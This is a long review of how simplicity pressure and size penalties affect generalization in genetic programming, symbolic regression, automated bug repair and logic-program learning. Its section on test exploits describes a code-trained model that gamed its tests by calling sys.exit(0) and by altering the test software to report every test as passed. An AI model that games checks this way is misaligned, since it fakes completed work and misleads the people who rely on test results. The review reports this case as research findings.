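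The number of objectives may also matter. Azad and Ryan describe a 2010 study by Castelli and colleagues that minimized both training error and the variance of the errors, and improved performance on a test set. Minimizing the number of nodes instead of the variance worked just as well, but controlling bloat with a single objective did not help. A search with two objectives keeps a variety of programs that balance them differently, and the benefit might come from that variety. Azad and Ryan's own size rule did not consistently reproduce the benefit.

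Gonçalves reports that the mixed results for Tarpeian selection came from Mahler and colleagues, who tried five strengths on each of three formula-fitting problems. The two strongest settings significantly worsened generalization on the first problem and significantly improved it on the second. The other 11 comparisons showed no significant difference.

Azad and Ryan suggest that size might be a better measure of simplicity when formulas use only arithmetic, as theirs did. A sine can add many bends to a curve with a single node. Arithmetic formulas usually need more nodes to add as many, although division can still produce a spike.

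### Choosing among finished formulas

Modern systems often return a list of formulas, from short and inaccurate to long and accurate, and the user has to pick one. Several criteria automate the choice. Each starts from the likelihood L, the probability that a formula and its assumed noise give to the training data. With p fitted constants and n training cases, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

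AIC = −2 ln L + 2p and BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n,

and lower is better. With 100 cases, an extra constant costs 2 under AIC and 4.6 under BIC. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) derives BIC as an approximation to the probability of the data averaged over all values of the constants, which holds when the data determine those constants sharply. Neither criterion charges anything for nodes that aren't fitted constants, so x and sin(x) count as equally complex.

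Description length charges for them too. A version by Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira is

−ln L + k ln u + Σ ln c + Σ(½ ln I + ln|θ|) − (p/2) ln 3,

where k is the number of nodes, u is the number of different symbols, c stands for fixed constants and θ for fitted ones. I measures how sharply the fit worsens when a fitted constant changes, so constants that need more precision cost more. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) argues that this is better founded than an improvised score for trading accuracy against size, such as the one in the program PySR.

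Soltani and colleagues tested these criteria on seven known functions. They generated 100 noisy training points from each function and 10,000 noise-free test points from the same range. They made competing formulas by replacing a random part of the true formula with a random expression and fitting the constants, then kept 100 that had lower training error than the true formula. The table shows the rank each criterion gave the true formula, where 1 is best.

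| Criterion | Mean rank | Range over seven functions |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 | 2–8 |
| BIC | 6.0 | 2–11 |
| AIC, corrected for small samples | 7.4 | 4–12 |
| AIC | 8.9 | 4–15 |
| Bootstrap estimate of error | 31.7 | 7–74 |
| Training error | 61.7 | 21–91 |

The bootstrap refits each formula to 200 copies of the data with added noise to measure how closely its predictions follow the noise. Selecting by description length gave the best generalization overall. The top-ranked formulas had the lowest or nearly the lowest test error on six of the seven functions, and were also the shortest. On the seventh, this criterion seems to have ruled out formulas that needed their extra length.

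Much of this success may depend on the experiment's design. The true formula was always among the candidates, and its competitors were selected for fitting the noise, so a criterion that penalizes complexity had a good chance of picking it. All the criteria except the bootstrap and training error also used the true noise level, which users rarely know. The experiment didn't test a plain node count, so we can't tell from it how much description length improves on one.

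Ramlan and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use, with formulas that genetic programming had evolved on 20 real data sets. They compared training error, AIC, BIC, description length and the PySR score as criteria for choosing a formula. Soltani and colleagues report that no criterion was reliable across all the data sets. Criteria that emphasized accuracy often chose formulas that overfitted, while those that emphasized simplicity chose formulas that underfitted. Soltani and colleagues suggest that the noise assumptions may not have suited the real data, or that the different source of candidate formulas may explain the discrepancy.

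Selecting by description length can also pick the wrong one of the two straight-line formulas. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, x + sin(31.416x) has a description length of about 15.9 units, and (x + x + x + x + x)/5 has one of about 16.9. Both make the same predictions at the fitness cases, so they fit the data equally well and the formula with the sine is selected. Simplifying the other formula to x would reverse the result. But as *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) points out, existing methods of complexity control assess a formula in whatever form the search produced.

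## Deleting code from evolved programs after the run

Instead of penalizing size during a run, one can shorten the evolved program afterward. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, did this to 899 evolved programs that had passed all their training cases, and the shortened versions worked on unseen inputs more often than the originals. Each shortened program has the same training errors as its original, so a better search or a closer fit can't explain the improvement, whereas either could in many experiments with penalties.

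### A language that tolerates deletion

Removing a random piece from an ordinary program usually leaves something that won't run. The language Push, designed for genetic programming, avoids this problem. It keeps a separate stack for each type of data, such as integers or true-or-false values. An instruction takes its arguments from the top of the stacks and puts its result on one of them. If the arguments aren't there, it does nothing. Push's only syntax rule is that parentheses must balance, so almost any deletion leaves a program that runs.

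Pantridge, Helmuth and Spector (2019), in *Comparison of Linear Genome Representations For Software Synthesis*, explain the language with a small program much like this one:

`(5 x int_gt exec_if (16) (x 2 int_mult))`

The input x is an integer. The first three items put "true" on the Boolean stack if x is greater than 5, and "false" otherwise. If the value is true, `exec_if` runs the first block, which puts 16 on the integer stack. Otherwise it runs the second block, which puts 2x there. The output is the number on top of the integer stack at the end.

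Suppose the task is to double the input, and the training inputs are 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The program passes all five cases, because 16 is the right answer for 8, but it also returns 16 for 6, 7 and every number above 8.

The simplification algorithm deletes a randomly chosen piece and runs the program on the training cases again. It keeps the deletion if the error on every case is unchanged, and otherwise puts the piece back. (Researchers who repair software automatically shorten their patches similarly, by dropping edits that aren't necessary to pass the tests.) Deleting the 2 from the example makes the program return 3 for an input of 3, so the algorithm puts the 2 back. Deleting `exec_if` changes none of the training errors. Both blocks now run, one after the other, and 2x ends up on top of the 16. The output is 2x for the five training inputs, and also for 6, 7 and 9, where it used to be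 wrong. The comparison and the 16 are now ineffective code, and further deletions can reduce the program to `x 2 int_mult`.

Algebraic simplification could not have made this repair, because its rules, such as replacing x × 1 with x, preserve the output for every possible input. According to Helmuth and colleagues, most earlier work simplified programs this way. In *Simplification of genetic programs*, Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022) call such methods exact and call methods that may change a program's behaviour approximate. The Push algorithm is exact on the training cases but may be approximate on other inputs.

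Each deletion of this kind risks breaking a correct program. If the task had been to double numbers up to 5 and return 16 for anything larger, the same five examples would have fitted it, but the original program would have been correct and deleting `exec_if` would have broken it. The algorithm always chooses the program with less code, following the version of Occam's razor that Domingos rejected as a general truth. Webb did the opposite by enlarging decision trees, and the larger trees mostly generalized slightly better.

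### The experiment

Simplification began as a way to make evolved programs readable. Spector and Helmuth (2014), in *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber*, ran the algorithm 100 times on each of a set of programs evolved for four problems, and measured only how much the programs shrank. The same program could end up at different sizes, because one deletion can make another possible or impossible. Helmuth later noticed that some programs that had failed on unseen inputs passed after simplification, and the 2017 study tested this systematically.

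Helmuth and colleagues used programs evolved on a benchmark of 29 introductory programming exercises, such as checking whether one list is the reverse of another. Each exercise had 100 evolutionary runs. The study used 24 exercises on which at least one run had produced a program that passed every training case. They counted a program as generalizing only if it also passed every case in an unseen test set.

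They compared five versions of the algorithm. One edits the program text, deleting one or two pieces (instructions, constants or whole blocks) in 80% of its steps and removing a pair of parentheses in the rest. The other four edit the genome, a flat list of genes from which the system builds the program, by switching off up to four genes at a time. One of these four does nothing else, one can also switch genes back on, one can also replace an instruction with a dummy that does nothing, and one can do both. Switching genes back on helps when an early deletion has blocked better ones. Dummies help because some Push programs count the instructions still waiting to run and use the total as a number, so deleting an instruction can change the result even if what it does is irrelevant.

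Each version simplified each program 100 times, with 10,000 steps per trial. One trial takes as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000, which is few compared with a run of hundreds of generations. On most problems, the average program size fell by at least half. The next table shows the counts of results across all trials.

| | Failed after simplification | Generalized after simplification |
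|---|---|---|
| Failed before | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| Generalized before | 3,735 | 289,265 |

Simplification raised the overall rate of generalization from 65% to 76%. Of the 156,404 simplifications that started from a program that did not generalize, 34% produced one that did. Of the 293,000 that started from a generalizing program, 1.3% produced one that no longer generalized.

### What the totals can support

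These numbers make the evidence look larger than it is, because the trials cover only 899 different programs, of which 586 generalized at the start and 313 did not. If a program contains one harmful branch that is easy to delete, all 500 trials on it may succeed for the same reason. The net gain is equivalent to about 100 of the 899 programs.

The programs are also unevenly spread across the problems. Nine problems had 734 of them, and two had one each. The largest improvement, as much as 25%, was on the Median problem, which had 93 programs. If the 25% means percentage points, Median alone accounts for roughly a fifth of the programs that simplification repaired.

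Counting each problem once deals with both difficulties, and the result still holds. All five versions improved generalization or left it unchanged on every problem except one. Helmuth and colleagues also ranked the originals and the five versions on each problem, with 1 as the best. The table gives the average ranks over the 24 problems.

| Programs | Rank for small size | Rank for generalization |
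|---|---|---|
| Simplified as text | 1.87 | 3.67 |
| Genome, with switching back on and dummies | 2.13 | 2.73 |
| Genome, with switching back on | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Genome, with dummies | 3.60 | 3.29 |
| Genome, switching off only | 4.60 | 3.33 |
| Original | 6.00 | 4.96 |

Every version did significantly better than the originals on generalization. This is good evidence that deleting code helps on these problems.

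It is less clear that the programs improved because they became smaller. Of the five versions, editing the text gave the smallest programs but the worst generalization. The differences in generalization are not statistically significant, so they don't show that the extra shrinking did harm, but they give no sign of a benefit either. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that much of the extra shrinking came from removing surplus parentheses, which count towards size but can't be removed by the genome versions. The four genome versions, however, rank in the same order on size and generalization.

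Helmuth and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, which found that programs that had failed to generalize were much more likely to be repaired if they shrank below a size of about 25 than if they stayed large. They call this a correlation, "if not causation". But the comparison pools all 24 problems, and the five with the worst generalization were among those with the largest simplified programs. Suppose that on an easy problem every simplified program has 15 pieces and 80% of them generalize, while on a hard problem every one has 100 pieces and 10% generalize. Pooling the two would produce a strong correlation between size and failure, even if size made no difference on either problem.

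The experiment could have separated these explanations by comparing how often smaller and larger simplifications generalized. Each version of the algorithm produced 100 simplifications of the same program, often of different sizes, but Helmuth and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### The program that simplification broke

The exception was Double Letters, which asks for a program that prints a string with every letter doubled and every exclamation mark tripled. Six evolved programs had passed the training cases, and simplification did not change how five of them behaved on the test set. The sixth generalized before simplification, but only 37 of the 100 versions made by simplifying its text still generalized, as did only 45 of the 100 made by switching off genes.

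Some of this program's code must have affected the result on a test string but not on any training string. Whether the algorithm removed that code depended on which deletions it happened to try. A user who had set some examples aside could simplify such a program several times and discard the versions that failed on those examples.

### Other systems

The closest thing to a replication is *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2018), which uses a different language and a different search. It improves one program at a time through small random changes, in a simplified assembly language with 32 instruction slots. Once a program passes every training case, it gains a point for each slot that holds an instruction that does nothing, so size never competes with accuracy. Unlike pure deletion, the search can keep replacing instructions after finding a solution,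 as long as the score doesn't fall below the current threshold.

Rosin measured how often programs that passed all the training cases generalized, averaging over 18 problems. The rate was 79.9% for all such programs that the search accepted along the way, 84.3% for the final, simplest program from each run, and 100% for runs that reached the smallest size found for their problem. The 4.4-point gain from simplification comes from comparing programs within the same runs, so differences in difficulty between problems can't have produced it. Only one of the 18 problems showed the reverse trend. The 100% figure is less certain because it may be based on few runs. If only one run per problem reached the smallest size, 18 successes out of 18 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 15%.

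Sobania (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Programs Synthesized by Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming*, reached a similar result without deleting code. Sobania let runs continue after the first program passed all the training cases and then chose the smallest program that passed, which improved generalization.

Push users now routinely simplify evolved programs. For *PSB2*, a second and harder set of 25 problems, Helmuth and Kelly (2021) simplified every program that passed its 200 training cases, then tested the simplified version. Most of the simplified programs generalized, but only 31 of 42 did on a problem about checking the length of tweets, and neither of two did on one about a bouncing ball. Helmuth and Kelly didn't test the unsimplified programs, so their results don't show how much simplification contributed.

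Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, evolved formulas to fit five real data sets, then replaced parts of each formula with smaller parts that gave the same outputs on all the training cases. The formulas became two to three times shorter on average. This could have changed predictions on new inputs, as deletion does in Push, but the test error of the best formulas stayed practically the same. The formulas used only the four arithmetic operations, so they had no branches that only an unseen input would trigger, and two arithmetic expressions that agree on dozens of training cases will usually agree everywhere.

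Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried a looser rule that allowed the outputs to differ somewhat. It made formulas 10 to 20 times shorter and improved the average formula in the population, but it made the best ones much worse on both training and test data, sometimes reducing them to a single node.

### Deletion after evolution and pressure during it

The Push result supports preferring the smaller of two programs that fit equally well. A penalty during evolution can also favor a smaller program that fits worse, which may be an advantage on noisy data. If a training label is wrong and a branch exists only to reproduce it, deleting the branch changes the error on that case, so the simplification algorithm restores the branch. A penalty could remove the branch. The programming exercises have no wrong labels, and Helmuth and colleagues leave classification and formula fitting to future work.

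A penalty can also remove code that evolution would have used later. An instruction that does nothing in a parent because its arguments are missing may become important in a child if a change earlier in the program supplies them. In *A quantitative analysis of the simplification genetic operator*, Zhan (2014) simplified Push programs during evolution on a problem about making change in US coins. Simplification raised the chance of finding a solution in the short term, but Zhan warns that it might remove useful material in the long term. Deleting code after the run avoids this risk because there are no later generations to use the code.

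In formula fitting, simplifying during the run has done better. *Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2024) describes a method that replaces parts of formulas with shorter parts that behave similarly. Validation error was often lower throughout runs that used this method than in ordinary runs, though one of its two variants did worse on a yacht data set. Much of the improvement may come from a better search. On housing data, however, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that validation error rose during the runs without simplification, a sign of overfitting.

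## When the shortest passing program is wrong: automated bug repair

Deleting code from evolved Push programs usually helped them work on unseen inputs. But in automated bug repair, which applies genetic programming to software that people wrote, a deletion often makes the tests pass by removing the feature that contained the bug.

### How GenProg repairs a program

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that evolves patches for ordinary C programs. The system starts with the faulty source code and a set of tests. The program fails at least one test, which demonstrates the bug, and passes the others, which check behaviour that the patch should preserve.

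Each member of GenProg's population is a modified copy of the program. Mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. Crossover exchanges the changes that two copies contain beyond a random point. GenProg never writes new statements, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly elsewhere. It mostly changes statements that run only during the failing test, rarely or never changes those that passing tests also run, and leaves the rest unchanged.

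A copy earns one point for each test it passes that the original program also passed, and ten for each test it passes that the original failed. Size doesn't affect this score, so GenProg reduces a patch only after finding it. In the 2012 experiments, a population of 40 evolved for at most ten generations under each of two settings, stopping when a copy passed every test. GenProg then discarded every change that the tests didn't require. The final patches for 16 programs averaged 5.1 lines.

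One of the 16 was a web server that trusted the length a client stated for the data it was sending. A negative length could crash the server or let an attacker take control of it. GenProg routed the data through code elsewhere in the server that checked the length. But when Le Goues and colleagues left out the test that sent legitimate data, GenProg disabled that function of the server.

The researchers also tested the repairs on new inputs, and 100,000 random requests revealed no new failures in three servers. But such checks can miss a lost feature. The PHP patch disabled replacement of single characters in text, yet a room-booking application written in PHP worked almost as well as before because it rarely depended on that feature.

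A larger evaluation followed, on 105 defects in eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code. SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014) reports 55 defects repaired, at an average cost of $7.32 each.

### What the patches did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches from that evaluation and found that 304 gave wrong output on the tests themselves, but the test scripts had accepted them by mistake. For an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which signals success. The patched version of PHP also ran its own test script, so a bad patch could make the script stop early and report success.

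That left 110 patches that really passed, covering 18 defects. Only five of these patches were correct, and they fixed two defects. Of the 110, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, although they often looked more complicated. They removed a statement or block, or inserted a return or exit that skipped it.

Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, and the patch removed whatever that test triggered. Some patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

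Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali deletes a statement or block, makes a condition always true or always false, or inserts a return. It tries these edits in a fixed order and accepts a patch if the program passes every test. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches deterministically.

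| System | Defects tried | Defects with a passing patch | Defects with a correct patch | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

Kali did at least as well as the others without evolving anything. In its three successes, the correct repair was to remove functionality. For the other 24 defects with a passing patch, Kali's edits were small and passed every test but were incorrect.

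Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the runs that had produced those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found no patches.

There are two likely reasons. Most of the defects had a single failing test, so a partial repair scored no better than the original program. GenProg may also have been unable to generate a correct patch, in which case a size penalty could not have helped. A later tool, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only three of those. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) likewise reports that correct patches from SPR and another tool, Prophet, lay outside the search spaces of GenProg, RSRepair and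 AE.

### Smaller patches on held-out tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting directly, using 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other from a correct solution. One set could therefore guide the repair while the other measured its quality.

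In 25.9% of 62,240 repair attempts, GenProg found a patch that passed all the tests it was given. The patched programs passed a median of 75% and a mean of 68.7% of the held-out tests. When the original program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. Giving GenProg a larger share of the instructor's tests improved the patches. The students' own final versions also failed many held-out tests, and the difference from GenProg's results was not statistically significant.

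Smith and colleagues also compared GenProg's patches before and after it removed unnecessary changes. They found no significant difference in the share of tests passed, although earlier work had claimed that this step reduced overfitting.

The Push and GenProg results don't necessarily conflict, because the two procedures remove different things. Simplifying a Push program deletes code from anywhere in the program. GenProg's procedure discards edits, which moves the program back towards the faulty original. If a discarded edit was a deletion, the deleted code returns, so a smaller patch can make the program longer. The procedure also has to keep a harmful edit if that edit makes the failing test pass.

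One student program was supposed to return the median of three numbers, but returned nothing in some cases where the third number was the median. One GenProg patch removed part of a condition and added a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This patch passes all six tests that guided the repair, but returns 8 instead of 6 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. Another, smaller patch only added a final line that returns the third number if no earlier rule applies, and it is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues describe it as reasonable apart from the student's "incorrect equality checks", but those checks return a value that occurs twice, which is always the median of three numbers.

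### Exploits that cost almost nothing

An exploit is a program that passes its tests because of a gap in them, without doing the intended task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of exploits, including three from program repair.

In the first, MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In the second, the fitness function compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and then it and all the other programs received perfect scores. The third experiment limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses no processor time.

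Suppose that a general solution to a task takes 120 bits, and that a lookup table storing the right answer for each test takes 20 bits per test. With five tests, the table takes 100 bits and is shorter than the general solution. With six, the two are the same length. All else being equal, a size penalty favors the general solution over memorization only when there are more than six tests.

An exploit of 15 bits, such as returning an empty list, would be shorter than both the general solution and the table for even a single test, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't make it longer. All three programs pass every test, so their description lengths differ only in program length, and the exploit's is the lowest. A simplicity prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit would give the exploit 2^105 times the weight of the general solution. The penalty that works against memorizing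 can therefore also favor exploits.

The Occam bound does not prevent this. If each program passes 100 tests, the bound at δ = 0.05 limits the exploit's error to 13.4% and the general solution's to 86.2%. But this error is only the chance of failing another test of the same kind, and the empty list passes every test that checks only the order of the output. Held-out tests would expose a lookup table but not this exploit.

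Adding tests of the same kind lengthens only the lookup table, but a different kind of test can rule out shorter exploits. If the output must also be as long as the input, the empty list fails, but a list of zeros of the right length passes and might take 30 bits. If the test compares the output with the correct list, the zeros fail too. As the tests rule out more exploits, the shortest one left gets longer, and once it needs more than 120 bits, the size penalty favors the general solution.

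The figure of 15 bits is realistic for a repair. Kali had between 737 and 1,699 possible edits to choose from for each of the 27 defects it patched, so 11 bits are enough to specify any one edit. Most of the other cases also fit. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and the networks that evolved had almost no connections, ignored the objects, and alternated between eating and not eating.

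Not all exploits are short. In another account, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to detect that environment's inputs and stop replicating there, while replicating faster everywhere else. Detecting the test presumably took extra code, so a size penalty might have discouraged this exploit.

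Lehman and colleagues chose these accounts from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the accounts can't show how common short exploits are. The repair results also can't show that a size penalty makes exploits more frequent, because GenProg found the empty-list exploit without a size penalty. Testing that would require running the same system with and without a penalty, on tests with a known gap.

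Models trained to write code find short exploits too. Anthropic's post *From shortcuts to sabotage*, published on November 21, 2025, describes a model that learned to cheat on its tests. According to a summary of the research by Failure First, one of the model's methods was to call `sys.exit(0)` inside the function it was supposed to write. This ends the process with exit code 0 before the tests can check anything, and a test system that looks only at the exit code counts it as a success. The weak scripts for the image library also looked only at the exit code.

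The exploit takes about 23 characters, including the line that imports the necessary module, whatever the function was supposed to compute. Another of the model's methods was longer and added a file that altered the testing software to report every test as passed. The case shows how little code an exploit may need, but not that training favored the shorter one because of its length.

### Looking for the smallest change

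Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015) hypothesize that a simple repair is less likely than a complex one to change behaviour that was already correct. Their tool, DirectFix, therefore looks for the smallest change that makes a program pass its tests.

DirectFix translates the program into a logical formula and treats each expression as a circuit of connected parts. In x > y, for example, the variables x and y are connected to the two inputs of the operator >. A solver must satisfy every constraint that represents a test, and as many as possible of the constraints that keep the original connections. DirectFix therefore finds and repairs the fault in a single step, because the connections that the solver drops show where the fault was.

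Mechtaev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a function that should report whether a string contains a given character. Its loop stops one position too early because the code has < where it needs <=. In the three tests, the function searches for a question mark twice and an exclamation mark once, and the right answer is always "true". One possible repair returns "true" whenever the character is one of those two marks, a small lookup table that fails for any other character. The simpler repair replaces < with <= and is correct.

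But an exploit as small as the correct repair also passes all three tests. The function's last line returns "false" when the loop finds nothing, and changing that word to "true" makes the function report that every string contains every character. The smallest-change rule rejects the lookup table but cannot distinguish the exploit from the correct repair. A fourth test, searching for a question mark in a string without one, would rule out both wrong repairs.

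Mechtaev and colleagues compared DirectFix with SemFix, a similar tool that ignores repair size. The table covers the 44 bugs that both tools repaired, although the paper's figures for the separate programs add up to 45. A regression means the repaired program gave a wrong answer when run on a much larger set of tests.

| | DirectFix | SemFix |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, in nodes added or removed | 2.31 | 6.36 |
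| Repairs at the same place as the correct one | 95% | 46% |
| Repairs equivalent to the correct one | 53% | 17% |
| Repairs that caused a regression | 31% | 54% |

Mechtaev and colleagues did not measure regressions for four of the bugs. Leaving these out raises the regression rates to about 34% for DirectFix and 59% for SemFix, which is still a large difference. The two tools use similar methods to write new expressions, so comparing them gives better evidence for small changes than comparing unrelated systems would. But DirectFix can search for fixes that change several lines at once, while SemFix can change only one, and this may explain some of DirectFix's advantage.

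The bugs also suited DirectFix. Mechtaev and colleagues acknowledge that most of them needed only small changes, and 30 of the 44 came from one 135-line air traffic control program. For the larger programs, they gave both tools a list of suspect functions. When a bug needs a long repair, the smallest change that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. Qi and colleagues found this in GenProg's benchmark, where the defects had required people to write complex patches.

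### A small edit and a small program

The success of DirectFix is consistent with the calculation about exploits, because a small edit to a mostly correct program can leave the program large. People wrote the original program to do the whole task, including the parts that no test covers. A small edit keeps most of their code, whereas a penalty on the size of the whole program favors removing any code that the tests don't need.

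Suppose a program takes 10,000 bits to write out and has one wrong operator. A 15-bit program that exploits the tests is much shorter in total than the corrected program. But if we measure only the size of the edit, the correction might take 13 bits, 10 to pick one of about 1,000 places and 3 to pick one of eight replacements. Deleting one of the program's 500 statements takes 9 bits, so the correct repair is nearly as short as the deletion, and one more test may be enough to decide between them.

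The deletion is still shorter, so counting edits alone would not have prevented most of the bad patches that Qi and colleagues found. The number of edits is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Deleting one statement can disable a whole feature, while replacing > with >= affects only the case where two values are equal. DirectFix is partly protected because it changes expressions rather than deleting statements, but changing a condition can also disable a feature.

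Later work found the same weakness in other tools. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2016) introduced *Angelix*, a successor to DirectFix that can repair several lines at once, and reported that SPR still deleted functionality in many of its passing repairs. In 2018, Lo, Le Goues and colleagues found that tools that reason about what the code means, as DirectFix does, also overfit. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that 73% to 81% of the patches in that study overfit on two benchmarks, one of them Smith and colleagues' collection of student programs.

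Prophet ranks patches by how closely they resemble successful patches that people wrote, using features learned from the histories of open-source projects. Qi and colleagues report that it correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects in GenProg's benchmark, while GenProg correctly repaired 2. Prophet also had a richer set of patches to choose from, so the ranking may not account for all the improvement.

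## Choosing among programs that fit the examples: the smallest against other criteria

A size penalty changes which programs an evolutionary run prefers and, because the preferred programs become parents, which programs it produces. Some of the runs that evolved neural networks missed a network that scores better on their own objective than the one they returned. When penalized programs do better on unseen inputs, either change could be the reason.

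Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, removed most of the second effect by using a search that provably finds a best-scoring program for each criterion. Their comparison covers more than 1,000 tasks, including games, drug design and picture puzzles, whereas Murphy and Pazzani listed every decision tree that fits a small data set.

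### Logic programs and an exact search

A logic program is a set of rules for deriving facts from other facts. For example, two rules define when one point in a network can be reached from another:

```
connected(X, Y) :- edge(X, Y).
connected(X, Y) :- edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and". X is connected to Y if an edge leads from X to Y, or if an edge leads from X to some Z that is connected to Y. Each item such as `edge(X, Y)` is a literal, and a program's size is its number of literals, here five. The learner receives background facts (the edges), positive examples that the program should derive, and usually negative examples that it should not.

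Suppose no path in the training examples has more than three edges. A program with separate rules for paths of one, two and three edges also fits, but it has nine literals and fails on paths with four edges. Preferring the smaller program would be right in this case.

Hocquette and Cropper used a system called Popper, which can rule out many programs without testing them. If a rule derives no positive example, adding conditions to it cannot change that, so Popper discards all the longer versions too. It passes the useful rules to a solver that finds the best combination. Hocquette and Cropper set no time limit, so each search ran until Popper had ruled out any better program.

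The comparison covered seven criteria. A false negative is a positive example that the program fails to derive, and a false positive is a negative example that it derives.

| Criterion | What it minimizes |
|---|---|
| Error | All errors |
| ErrorSize | All errors, then size |
| FnFp | False negatives, then false positives |
| FnFpSize | False negatives, then false positives, then size |
| FpFn | False positives, then false negatives |
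| FpFnSize | False positives, then false negatives, then size |
| MDL | Errors plus size |

The first six criteria form three pairs, and the two in each pair differ only in whether size breaks ties. ErrorSize is lexicographic parsimony pressure applied to a whole search, and it is still common in the field. For instance, *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) uses it to define the best program.

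The minimum description length (MDL) formula comes from *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2023). It counts each literal and each error as one unit instead of measuring them in bits, so it is a weighted size penalty with a parsimony coefficient of 1. Hocquette and Cropper acknowledge that other encodings are possible.

### What breaking ties by size did

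The tasks come from 25 domains. Four domains contain more than 90% of the tasks, and eight contain only one task each. Hocquette and Cropper ran each task three times and averaged the results within each domain, so one drug data set counts as much as 400 picture puzzles.

Error had the highest mean accuracy on unseen examples, 88%, followed by ErrorSize with 87% and MDL with 83%. The other four criteria were significantly worse. Counting ties, ErrorSize ranked first in 15 domains, MDL in 10 and Error in 7. Minimizing size may have brought small gains in many domains and larger losses in a few, which would explain why ErrorSize led in more domains than Error but had a slightly lower mean.

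The paired comparisons fit this. Under Error, minimizing size lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on data about Alzheimer's drugs, but raised it by 1 point on Zendo, a game of guessing a hidden rule, and by 2 points on string-transformation tasks. Under FnFp, it lowered accuracy by 8 points on NELL, a collection of sports facts, and raised it by 3 points on the string tasks. In many domains it made no difference. On the list-processing tasks, for example, the longer programs found under Error and FpFn just contained redundant conditions, a form of ineffective code.

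Hocquette and Cropper suggest that minimizing program size helps on synthetic tasks, whose designers often build in a simple rule, but not on real-world data. The differences within the pairs were statistically significant only on the synthetic data. Hocquette and Cropper conclude that preferring small programs is a bias that helps when it suits the domain, as Schaffer had argued about decision trees.

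The division between synthetic and real data is less clean than this suggests. Hocquette and Cropper classify the string tasks as real-world data because users posted them on online forums, yet minimizing size improved accuracy on them under all three criteria. The other real-world domains contain only 26 tasks in total, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. The graph problems are synthetic, and half of them require recursion, where a rule refers to itself, as the second `connected` rule does. Hocquette and Cropper say that minimizing size helps with recursion, but the graph problems have the third-worst result for size minimization under both Error and FnFp.

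The string tasks also give a rough idea of how much chance affects these comparisons. Each has five positive examples and no negative ones, so false positives should be impossible in training, and Error, FnFp and FpFn should all reduce to counting false negatives. Yet the reported gains from minimizing size are 2, 3 and 1 points. If the three criteria are equivalent there, differences of a point or two can come just from which of several tied programs the search returns.

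### The size limits that remained

The three criteria that don't consider size still choose among programs of limited size. Each task has a fixed set of permitted programs, shared by all seven criteria. Popper normally caps the number of variables and conditions in a rule, with a default of six variables, according to Logic and Learning Lab's *Popper* documentation. The algorithm also takes a maximum program size as an input. Hocquette and Cropper say they disabled the size constraint that makes Popper try small programs first, but it is unclear whether this also removed the maximum program size.

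They also discard some redundant rules under every criterion, including rules with redundant literals. This removes some ineffective code even when size isn't part of the score, but the results on the list-processing tasks show that some remains.

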